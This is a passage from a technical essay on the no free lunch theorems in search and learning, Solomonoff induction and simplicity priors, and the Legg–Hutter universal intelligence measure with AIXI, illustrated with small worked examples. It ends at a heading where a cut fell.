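The argument also doesn't show which method is ahead. Drawing a set at random and then a function from that set makes every function equally likely, so the original theorem applies and all methods tie until someone knows which set was drawn.

Igel and Toussaint note that the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. Their better argument is that in real problems some points are neighbors, and neighboring points don't have wildly different values. If a limit on steepness rules out jumps between a function's highest and lowest values, the set of functions that meet it isn't closed under relabelling, because relabelling can always put the highest point next to the lowest.

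An example with four points shows this. The points are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and two points are neighbors if their labels differ in one digit. Each function gives every point a value of 0, 1 or 2, and the set contains the functions whose values at neighboring points differ by at most 1. Of the 81 possible functions, 35 are in the set. One of them has a 0 at 00, a 2 at 11, and a 1 at each of the other points. Swapping the values at 01 and 11 puts the 2 next to the 0, so the new function is outside the set.

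### How much a broken condition is worth

The 35 functions also give an idea of how much a method can gain from the limit. Suppose the goal is to find a 2 in two looks. If the first look finds a 0, neither neighbor can have a 2, so only the opposite corner is worth trying. If the first look finds a 1, a given neighbor has a 2 in five of the 17 remaining functions and the opposite corner in four. A method that always makes the right choice finds a 2 on 15 of the 35 functions (43 percent), and one that always makes the wrong choice finds a 2 on 13 (37 percent). The difference is small even though the limit excludes more than half of all functions.

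Igel and Toussaint call this kind of gain a "free appetizer", a phrase from the title of a 1999 paper by Droste, Jansen and Wegener. Marshall and Hinton (2009) point out in *Beyond No Free Lunch* that breaking the condition guarantees only that at least one pair of methods differs on at least one measure. A better method could still be very hard to find.

Droste, Jansen and Wegener also proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem, which limits how far success on one function carries over to similar ones. Igel describes it for functions whose points are strings of *n* binary digits. With *n* = 30, there are about a billion points. For any method and any function, even one on which the method does extremely well, there are an enormous number of other functions that differ from it at no more than 1,024 points, but on which the method has at most one chance in 1,024 of finding the best value within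 1,024 looks. In general, each 1,024 here is 2^(*n*/3). Many of these other functions can be described by a program only slightly longer than the one for the original.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because checking 1,024 points leaves nearly all of the billion unseen, and a better value could easily lie at one the method rarely checks. This is a good reason not to assume that an agent will do well on every problem resembling those in a benchmark. But the theorem gives only the number of functions on which the method does badly, not how likely they are to come up in practice. If the best values in real problems seldom lie at points the method rarely checks, it will still do well on average.

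Recent experiments don't settle how large the differences are. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, took all 24 fixed orders of visiting four points and counted how many looks each order needed to find a 0 on each of the 16 functions. The function with no 0 counted as four looks. Every order needed a total of 30 looks. On an efficiency scale where finding the 0 on the first look scores 1 and finding it on the last look scores 0, every order averaged 0.71. On single functions, the orders differed by up to three looks. The original theorem predicts all of these results.

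Sroka then built two more benchmarks by adding and subtracting the functions, and reports that average efficiency was about 0.33 lower on both. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the test compared benchmarks, not orders, so it isn't evidence that any order is better than another. The new scores are also doubtful. The sum of f4 and f9 is f13, one of the original 16 functions, so an order must need the same number of looks for both. Yet Sroka reports that one order needs three looks for the sum and four for f13.

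The study also includes larger problems, of sizes 10 to 100, with four looks allowed. At size 30, Sroka compared ten orders on 50 functions and found gaps of 22 to 30 percentage points between the best and worst orders. At size 100, with three orders and three functions, the gaps were 6 to 19 points. The functions came from three classes: those with about as many 0s as 1s, those with at least 91 percent of their values the same, and "symmetric" functions, whose value depends only on how many 1s the point's label contains.

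Whether a function belongs to the balanced class or the 91 percent class depends only on how many times it takes each value, so both classes are closed under permutation. All orders must therefore tie over each whole class, and any gap in an evenly drawn sample is due to chance in which functions were drawn. The symmetric class isn't closed under permutation, so a gap there could reflect a real difference between orders, but Sroka tested at most 17 symmetric functions at any size, and only one at size 100.

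### Differences that remain with equal weights

Some comparisons separate methods even when every function has the same weight, because they use information that the theorems don't cover. One kind compares two methods function by function. The theorem guarantees that both methods have the same list of scores across all functions, but they can still score differently on a particular function. In the earlier example of a head-to-head minimax difference, someone who wants to avoid losing by a large margin would choose the adaptive method.

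Someone who counts wins would choose the fixed method instead, because it leads on five functions and the adaptive method leads on four. With the same scores, the ranking still depends on how people compare them, even after they agree on the weights.

Methods can also differ when some mistakes are worse than others. Wolpert's *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) deals with measures of error other than right or wrong. Suppose the value at an unseen point is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Each guess has a one in three chance of being right. But if the penalty is the square of the distance from the true value, the average penalty is 2/3 for always guessing 1 and 5/3 for always guessing 0.

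Squaring the error also breaks the tie between cautious and confident forecasters in the oatmeal example. A forecast of one half now has a loss of 0.25 every day, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an average loss of 0.5.

These differences have little to do with learning. When all functions have equal weight, the best learner under squared error ignores its examples and always guesses the middle value. It ranks first because the middle is never very far from the truth.

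Methods also stop being equal if they can revisit points. Marshall and Hinton show that a search with repeats is equivalent to a search without repeats in a larger space, where some points are copies that must have the same value as their originals. The set of functions that meet this requirement isn't closed under permutation, because a permutation can give a copy a different value from its original.

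Marshall and Hinton also prove that a randomly chosen method without repeats does at least as well on average as a randomly chosen method with unnecessary repeats, as long as finding more values never lowers the score. Unusually for a ranking of methods, this result holds for any weighting of any set of problems, but it distinguishes methods only by whether they make unnecessary repeats.

The most interesting exception is *self-play*, in which players practice against each other to train a champion for a later match. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, score the champion's chosen move by its payoff against the worst possible reply. They illustrate this with a game in which the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is 1/2 or 1. The four combinations of move and reply again give 16 possible payoff functions, all weighted equally.

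Suppose training tries one reply to each move, and move 1 earns 1/2 while move 2 earns 1. Move 1 is certain to score 1/2, because the opponent can always give the reply tried in training. Move 2 scores 1 if it also earns 1 against the untried reply, and 1/2 otherwise, so it averages 3/4. A champion that picks the more promising move after each possible result of training averages about 0.69 over all 16 functions. One that picks the less promising move averages about 0.56, and one that ignores its training averages 0.625.

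The average also depends on which replies are tried in training. Trying both replies to move 1, and switching to move 2 unless both yield 1, raises the average to about 0.72. Wolpert and Macready find the same advantage in larger games, where testing one move thoroughly does better on average than testing many moves once each.

This holds even if payoffs follow no pattern, so that a payoff seen in training gives no information about an untried reply. In ordinary search the score depends only on the values found, but in self-play it also depends on the payoff function itself, through replies that training may never have tried. A single reply that gives a move a low payoff limits what that move can score, so the champion can learn something about the final match without generalizing.

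The advantage also remains when the opponent is imperfect. If the opponent knows only one of the four payoffs and otherwise replies at random, the two moves in the example are worth 0.625 and 0.875, which is the same difference of 0.25. But the advantage does depend on having a champion. In the usual models of biological coevolution, species adapt to each other without choosing a champion for a final match, and Wolpert and Macready show that all methods then tie again.

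## Prediction that gives simple patterns more weight

Giving some problems more weight than others can break the tie, because observations then help predict what comes next. The best-known proposal gives more weight to patterns that a short computer program can produce. Streeter showed that such weights generally break the tie between search methods, but did not show how large the advantage is. It is large for predicting a sequence and small for searching. People disagree about what justifies the weights.

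### Measuring simplicity by program length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in binary digits (bits), of the shortest program that produces it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of a million 1s with the results of a million coin tosses. A very short program can print the 1s. A program for the coin tosses would probably need about a million bits, because it would have to contain the results.

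Very few strings are simple. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(*n* − 10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. If every string gets equal weight, almost all the weight therefore goes to strings that no much shorter program can produce.

Program length depends on the programming language. The *reference machine* is the universal computer, or language, that somebody chooses for measuring it. A universal computer can run programs written for any other computer if it has an interpreter, a program that translates between the two. The *invariance theorem* follows from this. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

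|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*,

where K_U(*x*) is the complexity of *x* on machine U. Putting an interpreter for V in front of a V program turns it into a U program, so K_U(*x*) is at most K_V(*x*) plus the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction. If the longer of the two interpreters takes 10,000 bits, the two complexities never differ by more than 10,000 bits.

A difference of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but it could reverse any comparison between strings of 100 bits. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if the two machines are fixed first, the complexities per digit they assign converge as the string gets longer. But if the string is fixed first, someone can pick two machines that assign it complexities differing by any amount, for example by building the string into one of them.

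### Predicting with every program at once

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using program length for prediction. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to write a program for the reference machine. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 2^10, and in general a program of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ). The *Solomonoff prior* of a string *x* is the probability that the output starts with *x*:

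M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over the programs *p* that print something starting with *x*, leaving out any that merely add digits to another program on the list. *Solomonoff induction* then gives the next digit a probability of M(*x*1)/M(*x*) of being a 1. A string gets a high prior if it has one short program or many longer ones. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a combination of Occam's razor, which favors the simplest theory, with Epicurus's older advice to keep every theory that fits the observations.

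*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses the example of a row of ten zeros. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs fit it: a 10-bit program that prints zeros forever, and a 16-bit program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−16), a ratio of 64 to 1, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 64/65, or about 98 percent.

On another reference machine, the program that switches to ones could be shorter. If the two programs' lengths are swapped, the same calculation puts the probability of a 1 at 98 percent. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's made-up color "grue", which covers green things observed so far and blue things not yet observed. Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language starts with, though most people would say it is.

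### How far the mixture can fall behind

Solomonoff induction has a guarantee that holds for any reference machine and can be proved in three lines. Errors are measured by *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability *p* to what happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit if *p* was 1/2 and 2 bits if it was 1/4. Over a sequence *x*, the losses add up to log₂(1/ν(*x*)), where ν(*x*) is the product of the probabilities that the predictor ν gave to each digit in turn.

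1. Take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, … with positive weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … that add up to at most 1. Their mixture ξ gives *x* the probability ξ(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ*ν*ᵢ*(*x*).
2. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(*x*) ≥ *wᵢ*ν*ᵢ*(*x*) for every predictor on the list.
3. Taking logarithms gives log₂(1/ξ(*x*)) ≤ log₂(1/ν*ᵢ*(*x*)) + log₂(1/*wᵢ*).

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any predictor *i* on the list by at most log₂(1/*wᵢ*), whatever the sequence's length or source. In the example with two programs, the weights are 64/65 and 1/65. If the ten zeros are followed by ones, the mixture loses log₂ 65 bits, or about 6, on the eleventh digit and nothing after that. A predictor that gave every digit a probability of one half would lose about as much over six digits.

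Solomonoff induction is a mixture of this kind over all programs, with a weight of roughly 2^(−ℓ) for a program of length ℓ. Its total loss is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of any 1,000-bit program, even over a billion digits. One of the programs always predicts 50–50, so even on a patternless sequence, Solomonoff induction can't do much worse than guessing. Like the adaptable coin player, it trades a small loss in some environments for a large gain in others.

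Like the guarantees of learning theory, this guarantee is compatible with the no free lunch theorems. When all sequences count equally, it still holds, but hardly any of them have a short program that predicts them well.

### A small gain for learners

Solomonoff induction gets feedback after each prediction, but a supervised learner gets none after training. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a limit on the total number of errors doesn't determine when they happen, so all the errors could come after training. They therefore studied supervised learning separately.

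Lattimore and Hutter consider all strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. The learner sees all but *k* of the labels and has to guess the rest. If all possible labellings have equal weight, every learner is wrong half the time. They prove that if the labellings have weights from the Solomonoff prior, and *n* is large enough, some learner is wrong less than half the time.

If every label the learner has seen is a 1, it guesses 1 for the others. In all other cases, it follows either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1", whichever does better on average across those cases. At least one of these rules must be right half the time or more, since each is right exactly when the other is wrong.

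The gain comes from the special case. The labelling with a 1 everywhere has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed amount however many strings there are. The other labellings that fit have a 0 somewhere among the *k* unseen strings. A program for one of these must also specify where the 0s are, which takes more and more bits as *n* grows, so their weights shrink toward zero.

Suppose the labelling with a 1 everywhere has a weight of 0.01 and the other labellings that fit have a combined weight of 0.001. The learner's error is then at most 0.989/2 + 0.001 = 0.4955, or 49.55 percent instead of 50. Lattimore and Hutter rightly call their proposition "extremely weak". It covers a learner that has already seen nearly every label, and the learner's whole advantage in the proof comes from a single labelling.

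They doubt that even the best learner does well under the Solomonoff prior if the training data are badly chosen. In their example there are 16 strings, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. Suppose the training set is the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111. All of their labels are 0, so the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If a coin toss decided whether to include each string, there would be only one chance in 256 of leaving out all eight strings that start with 1. (With so few strings, the simplest rule also depends heavily on the reference machine. Lattimore and Hutter expect this problem to disappear with more than 1,000 strings and a natural machine.)

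With randomly chosen training data they get a much stronger result. Their second learner picks the simplest labelling that fits the training set. If the training set is a small fraction θ of *n* cases, the share of errors on the rest is at most about

2K / (*n*θ),

where K is the complexity of the correct labelling. For a labelling with a complexity of 1,000 bits, a million cases and a tenth of them in the training set, that is about 2 percent. This result doesn't average over a prior at all. It holds for each labelling separately, and is useful for those with a complexity far below the number of cases. But nobody can run the learner exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string.

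### An even smaller gain for search

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, ask the same question about search. They give each function a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, and count how many points a method checks before it finds the highest value.

Some methods perform better than others if there are enough points. For example, one group contains the functions with a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a program whose length doesn't depend on the number of points can describe the function. There are too few short programs to describe every function in the group this way, so some need at least log₂|X| − 1 bits, where |X| is the number of points. Functions in the same group therefore have different weights, which violates the condition for a tie.

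The same functions limit the gain. Everitt and colleagues call them needle-in-a-haystack functions, since every look before the last finds a 0 and gives no hint of where the 1 is. They are all fairly simple, because a program only has to specify the position of the 1. With a million points, that takes about 20 bits plus a fixed amount. Each of them therefore gets a weight of at least *c*/|X| for some constant *c*. With equal weights on the needles, every method needs (|X| + 1)/2 looks on average, so under the simplicity weights every method needs at least

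*c*(|X| + 1)/2

looks on average. If *c* were 0.001, a million points would take at least 500 looks and a billion points at least 500,000. The cost grows in proportion to the number of points whatever the method, even for methods that no computer could run.

Prediction is easier than search because a surprise adds little to a predictor's total loss. If a predictor saw the values of a needle function in order, the mixture bound would limit its total loss to about 20 bits plus a constant. A searcher that knows there is exactly one 1 still has to look for it.

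Every simple search method also has a simple function on which it does worst. For any method that a computer can run, a slightly longer program can try the method on every function and print one of these worst cases. Since that function has a short description, it gets a weight that doesn't shrink as the number of points grows. Everitt and colleagues add that this weight might be around 2^(−100) for a method with a 100-bit program, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. Their bounds show that simplicity alone doesn't make a search easy, but they don't rule out large differences between methods.

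### Reasons to favor short programs

Lattimore and Hutter reject equal weights because such weights would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after 1,000 years of blue skies. They admit that favoring simplicity is also a bias, but consider it a universal one because it doesn't prefer one kind of structured problem to another. Everitt and colleagues assume that some unknown program generated the function. They then find it natural to treat all programs alike, which is what choosing each bit of a program with a fair coin flip does.

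Treating all programs alike and treating all functions alike are both ways of being neutral, but they lead to opposite conclusions about learning. The conclusion drawn from treating programs alike therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the world runs on a program, and on the language chosen for writing that program.

A purely mathematical argument also favors simplicity, but only weakly. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length. If the weights add up to 1, the programs longer than some length must together have less than 1 percent of the weight, and those longer than some greater length less than a millionth. So every such weighting eventually favors shorter programs. But the first of these lengths could be a trillion bits, and among programs shorter than that, the weights can favor any pattern, including grue.

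Ebtekar and colleagues also note that any set of probabilities counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. Someone who gives *x* a probability of 1/1,024 can invent a code in which *x* has a 10-bit name, and name everything else by the same rule, so that the most probable things have the shortest names. Anyone who argues for favoring simplicity therefore has to explain why it should be measured in one particular language.

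### Do data and neural networks favor simplicity?

Another possible justification is that simple patterns are common. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks have biases that suit it. Complex strings are very uncommon in practice, even though they make up nearly all possible strings.

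Some of the evidence about networks comes from a 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues. As Sterkenburg describes it, they randomly set the parameters of an untrained network that turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer, and recorded which function it computed. The probability of a function followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is its complexity as estimated by Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method. A function whose estimated complexity is ten bits higher would thus turn up about a thousandth as often. The results changed little when the random parameters were drawn in different ways.

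A single artificial neuron with two inputs shows a similar effect. It answers 1 if *ax* + *by* + *c* is positive and 0 otherwise, where *x* and *y* are the inputs. There are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the points 00, 01, 10 and 11. If *a*, *b* and *c* are independent random numbers from the same bell curve, the neuron computes one of the two constant functions, f0 or f15, about 55 percent of the time. That figure would be 12.5 percent if all 16 functions were equally likely.

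But the neuron cannot compute f6, which is 1 when the two digits differ, although many programming languages have a single instruction for it. So what is simple for a neuron can differ from what is simple for a programmer. Larger networks can compute f6, but they could still have biases of their own. Sterkenburg accepts that Mingard and colleagues found a real bias and that it may matter. He objects to treating it as an approximation of one universal bias toward simplicity, since a different compression method would define a different bias.

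In other systems, the link between simplicity and probability is looser. According to *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022), some simple patterns are improbable. In one test with a finite-state transducer, a basic machine that turns one string into another, predictions based on complexity were only 63 percent accurate when patterns were sampled uniformly. The paper concludes that the argument for preferring simpler hypotheses about the physical world is "somewhat weakened".

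Ebtekar and colleagues survey further work on possible mechanisms. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that wide networks with random parameters are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. In 2026 Arthur Jacot linked the size of a network's parameters, under certain assumptions, to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network in 2024 to approximate Solomonoff induction, using only the output of random programs. Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended this work in 2026 by improving the source of the programs along with the network.

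Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data alone can't explain why these networks do well on inputs they weren't trained on. Some of the bias toward simple patterns must come from the network and the way it learns. It is still unknown whether this bias extends to all short programs.

### Why past success can't justify the bias

Even perfect evidence that favoring simple patterns has worked so far would not prove that it will keep working, because learning a bias from past problems is itself a learning problem. Wolpert made this point in his 2023 reply to Schurz.

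Ebtekar and colleagues state this result as a corollary of the ordinary theorem. The trick is to treat each problem's function as a single value, with the problem's place in the series (first, second, third) as the input. Suppose each problem has *n* inputs and *k* possible answers for each input, so there are *k^n* possible functions. After *m* of *N* problems have been solved, the rest can turn out in *k*^((*N* − *m*)*n*) ways. Each possible function comes next in exactly *k*^((*N* − *m* − 1)*n*) of them.

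A series of four problems drawn from the 16 functions can continue in 256 ways after the first two. If both solved problems were constant functions, the third is f0 in 16 of the 256 and f6 in another 16. The rule "expect something simple" has succeeded twice, but f0 and f6 still have equal shares of the possible continuations, and they would after any number of successes in a longer series.

This is why Goldblum and colleagues' argument from real data doesn't satisfy Ebtekar and colleagues, who agree that low complexity explains why learning works but ask what that complexity is measured relative to, and why.

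### Starting from the information at hand

Ebtekar and colleagues ask which rivals a predictor has to compete with, rather than arguing that the world is simple. The rivals that matter are the programs people could obtain. A program that happens to contain next year's sports results doesn't matter, because nobody could have written it on purpose. They take this idea of *accessibility* from Schurz and measure it by program length on a machine that already has all the available information.

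They call that information, together with the machine, an *information vantage point*. Somebody with only a bare computer needs a long program to produce the text of *Hamlet*. Somebody with an internet connection needs a one-line download command, and somebody who has memorized the play needs only the title. The same goes for programming languages and trained models. A learner with access to a better language can look it up, so the choice of reference machine matters less.

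Let *q* be the available information and let M^*q* be Solomonoff induction on a machine that can read *q*. Let μ*ₚ* be the predictor that a program *p* defines. The theorem is that for any data *x*,

L(M^*q*, *x*) − L(μ*ₚ*, *x*) ≤ I^*q*(*p* : *x*) + *c*,

where L is total log loss and *c* depends only on the reference machine. The term I^*q*(*p* : *x*) is the information about *x* that *p* contains and *q* doesn't. It equals log₂(M^(*p*,*q*)(*x*) / M^*q*(*x*)), the number of bits Solomonoff induction would save on *x* if it could read *p* as well as *q*. In words, a rival can beat M^*q* only by about as many bits as it contains extra information about the data.

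The proof resembles that of the mixture bound:

1. The difference between the two losses is log₂(μ*ₚ*(*x*) / M^*q*(*x*)).
2. Solomonoff induction with access to *p* can run *p*, so it gives *x* at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ*ₚ* does. Giving it *q* as well can lower that probability by at most another fixed factor.
3. Replacing μ*ₚ*(*x*) with M^(*p*,*q*)(*x*) therefore adds at most a constant, and the result is I^*q*(*p* : *x*) + *c*.

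Suppose *x* is the results of 1,000 evenly matched games. A program that contains the results loses nothing, while M^*q* loses about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because the program has 1,000 bits of extra information about the results. A program that works only from published statistics has almost no extra information, so it can't do much better than M^*q*. A second theorem shows that, on average, a short program can't create a predictor with much extra information about the data, even using random numbers.

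None of this shows that the next problem will be predictable. If the data have no pattern, M^*q* will do about as badly as guessing, and so will every other accessible predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that. They claim that M^*q* never does much worse than the best predictor with the same information, and a ranking also needs only this kind of relative comparison.

That top ranking depends on log loss, which rewards hedging. Suppose instead that predictors must output 0 or 1 and are scored by their number of mistakes. Then every predictor gets every digit wrong on some sequence, while one of two very simple rules, "always 0" or "always 1", gets at least half the digits of that sequence right. Ebtekar and colleagues note that their bound fails here even for M^*q*, although they doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally. Most agents have to commit to actions, so this is a serious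 gap in the argument if the aim is to rank agents by intelligence.

### No computable predictor finds every pattern

The other limitation is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them, so no computer can calculate M exactly. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument which implies that no computer can run a predictor that finds every computable pattern.

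For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that has a computable pattern, but for which the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting the digit with the lower predicted probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal.

Neth points out that for a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the sequence is 0, 0, 0, and so on. Laplace's rule of succession is a less trivial predictor. It estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first digit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second digit is 1. This returns the estimate to 1/2, and the sequence continues to alternate between 0 and 1. The pattern is simple enough for a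 child to continue, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2.

Anyone can repair the predictor by adding the sequence it fails on to those it can predict, but the new predictor will fail on another sequence. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves the theorems about rivals that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite. He also shows that, for some kinds of learning, every method has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the method fails.

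Belot also shows that failure is, in a sense, far more common than success. Suppose a method succeeds on an infinite sequence if it predicts every digit correctly from some point on. After that point, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so a finite opening is enough to identify any sequence on which it succeeds. There are only as many finite openings as whole numbers, but there are uncountably many infinite sequences, which is a larger infinity.

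If errors are allowed as long as they become vanishingly rare, a method succeeds on uncountably many sequences. Belot shows that these sequences still form a *meagre* set. Meagreness can be defined with a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many digits as they like. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting sequence outside it. Here the second player can do this by adding, on each turn, a long stretch of digits that the method gets wrong.

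A meagre set can still have probability 1. For example, the sequences in which the share of 1s settles at one half form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. So we can't infer from Belot's comparison of sizes how often a method will fail in practice. His results about rival methods matter more for ranking, because they rule out a best method without relying on anyone's choice of weights.

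### What simplicity adds

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction are that it depends on the reference machine and that no computer can run it. Defenders reply that the predictions from different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, and that computers can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

Neth argues that the two answers, convergence and computable approximation, don't work together. Different versions of Solomonoff induction converge because they all assign probability zero to the same events. Putnam's argument implies that every computable approximation assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between approximations. Two approximations may then never agree, and the same evidence can even drive them toward maximal disagreement. Even when predictions do converge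 in the long run, they can still differ about what follows a short row of zeros.

Sterkenburg doubts that program length explains why Solomonoff induction works. The guarantee comes from step 2 of the mixture bound, which needs only that every predictor on the list gets some weight. Sterkenburg shows that generating the programs with a biased coin yields the same family of predictors, even though programs of equal length can then have different weights. Simplicity weights do keep the extra loss in the bound small against rivals with short programs, but this helps only if those rivals tend to predict well, which the bound doesn't show.

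He also thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is nearly empty, because any predictor that a computer can run counts as an approximation under some choice of reference machine and time limit. Ebtekar and colleagues list him, Neth, Daniel Herrmann and Simon McGregor among those who challenge the idea that Solomonoff induction is a "gold standard". Their vantage point deals with part of the problem by tying the choice of machine to information that the learner actually has, but it doesn't determine which approximation a learner with limited time should use.

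Schurz's alternative, *meta-induction*, considers only accessible prediction methods rather than every program. It tracks how well each method has done and aims to do nearly as well as the best of them. The mixture bound illustrates this for a short list. With eight forecasters and equal weights, the mixture loses at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits more than the best forecaster over any sequence, and with 1,000 forecasters at most about 10. A computer that can run the forecasters can also run the mixture, and no judgment about simplicity is needed. But if all eight forecasters are bad, the mixture may be just as bad, and someone still has to choose which forecasters to include.

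## The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence

Predictors don't affect the sequence they predict, but most agents change their surroundings by acting. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure to rank such agents. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

### Building the measure

Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula in four steps:

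1. *Choose the environments.* They include every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. A series of coin tosses qualifies, because a program can calculate the odds without knowing the results. They leave out all other environments because nobody could run them on a computer, and most would have too little structure to learn from.
2. *Score the agent in each environment.* The score V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, which can't exceed 1. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage. But a discount of 5 percent per cycle makes an agent look only about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks need more.
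3. *Weight the environments.* There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Each one gets 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description on the reference machine (its Kolmogorov complexity). Every extra bit halves the weight.
4. *Add up the weighted scores.*

The result is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments. The weights add up to at most 1, so every agent gets a number between 0 and 1. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so this is a total ordering. It is also an absolute scale, unlike IQ, which only compares a person with other people.

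Legg and Hutter justify the weights by pointing out that IQ tests already reward a preference for simplicity. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, and an answer of 58 gets no credit, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 58 for *k* = 1 to 5.

A preference for simplicity can still fail badly in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whoever says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore want a test that rewards sensible choices on average, over many environments.

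### How the sample agents rank

Legg and Hutter compare a few simple agents. One acts at random and gets a low score because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Another, Deep Blue, plays chess extremely well, but if the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, the game would add at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score.

Legg and Hutter rank a basic learner above both of these. For each observation, it records the rewards that followed each action, then picks the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. It can't learn to alternate between two actions because it doesn't store its previous action. A second learner stores the last two cycles of interaction, so it can learn to alternate, and they rank it higher.

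The third learner also looks two rewards ahead, which helps it in a game with a playground slide. An agent gets a small reward in every cycle it rests at the bottom. It gets nothing for climbing, but sliding down in the next cycle gives 16 times the reward that resting in that cycle would. Rewards halve with every cycle, so an agent that always climbs collects about five times as much in total as one that always rests. The first two learners consider only the next reward, so they mostly rest.

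This order is plausible, but the argument for it is informal. A learner with a longer memory has more combinations to track, so it learns more slowly when only the last observation matters. It ranks higher only if the environments that need the longer memory have enough weight. Legg and Hutter concede that more complex agents are usually difficult to rank. They don't know where humans would rank either. Much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses, and they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

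### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) call it a mathematical solution to the problem of collecting as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning. It treats the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as probabilities and updates them on everything it has observed. Then it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

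Suppose there were only two environments, each lasting two rounds. The first has a 3-bit description and gives a reward of 0.5 whenever the agent presses left. The second has a 4-bit description and gives a reward of 0.5 whenever the agent presses right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so AIXI initially assigns a probability of 2/3 to being in the first. It presses left, then switches to right if it gets no reward. Its total reward is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, for a score of 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.156. An agent that always presses left scores 0.125, as does one that presses right first and switches if it gets no reward.

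AIXI ranks first by definition. The measure is an agent's expected reward when the weights are treated as the probabilities of the environments, and AIXI is the agent that maximizes this expected reward. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ordering that Hutter designed to fit AIXI's equations.

No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get as close to its score as anyone likes. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for the first *k* steps and then takes the same action forever. They discount later rewards, so for a large enough *k* the remaining steps hardly affect the score.

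It may seem odd to call a lookup table intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block raised this objection to the Turing test, which a machine could in principle pass by looking up all its answers. Legg and Hutter reply that they care only about how well an agent performs. They also leave the amount of computation an agent uses out of the definition, since a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human wouldn't be more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

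### The reply to the no free lunch objection

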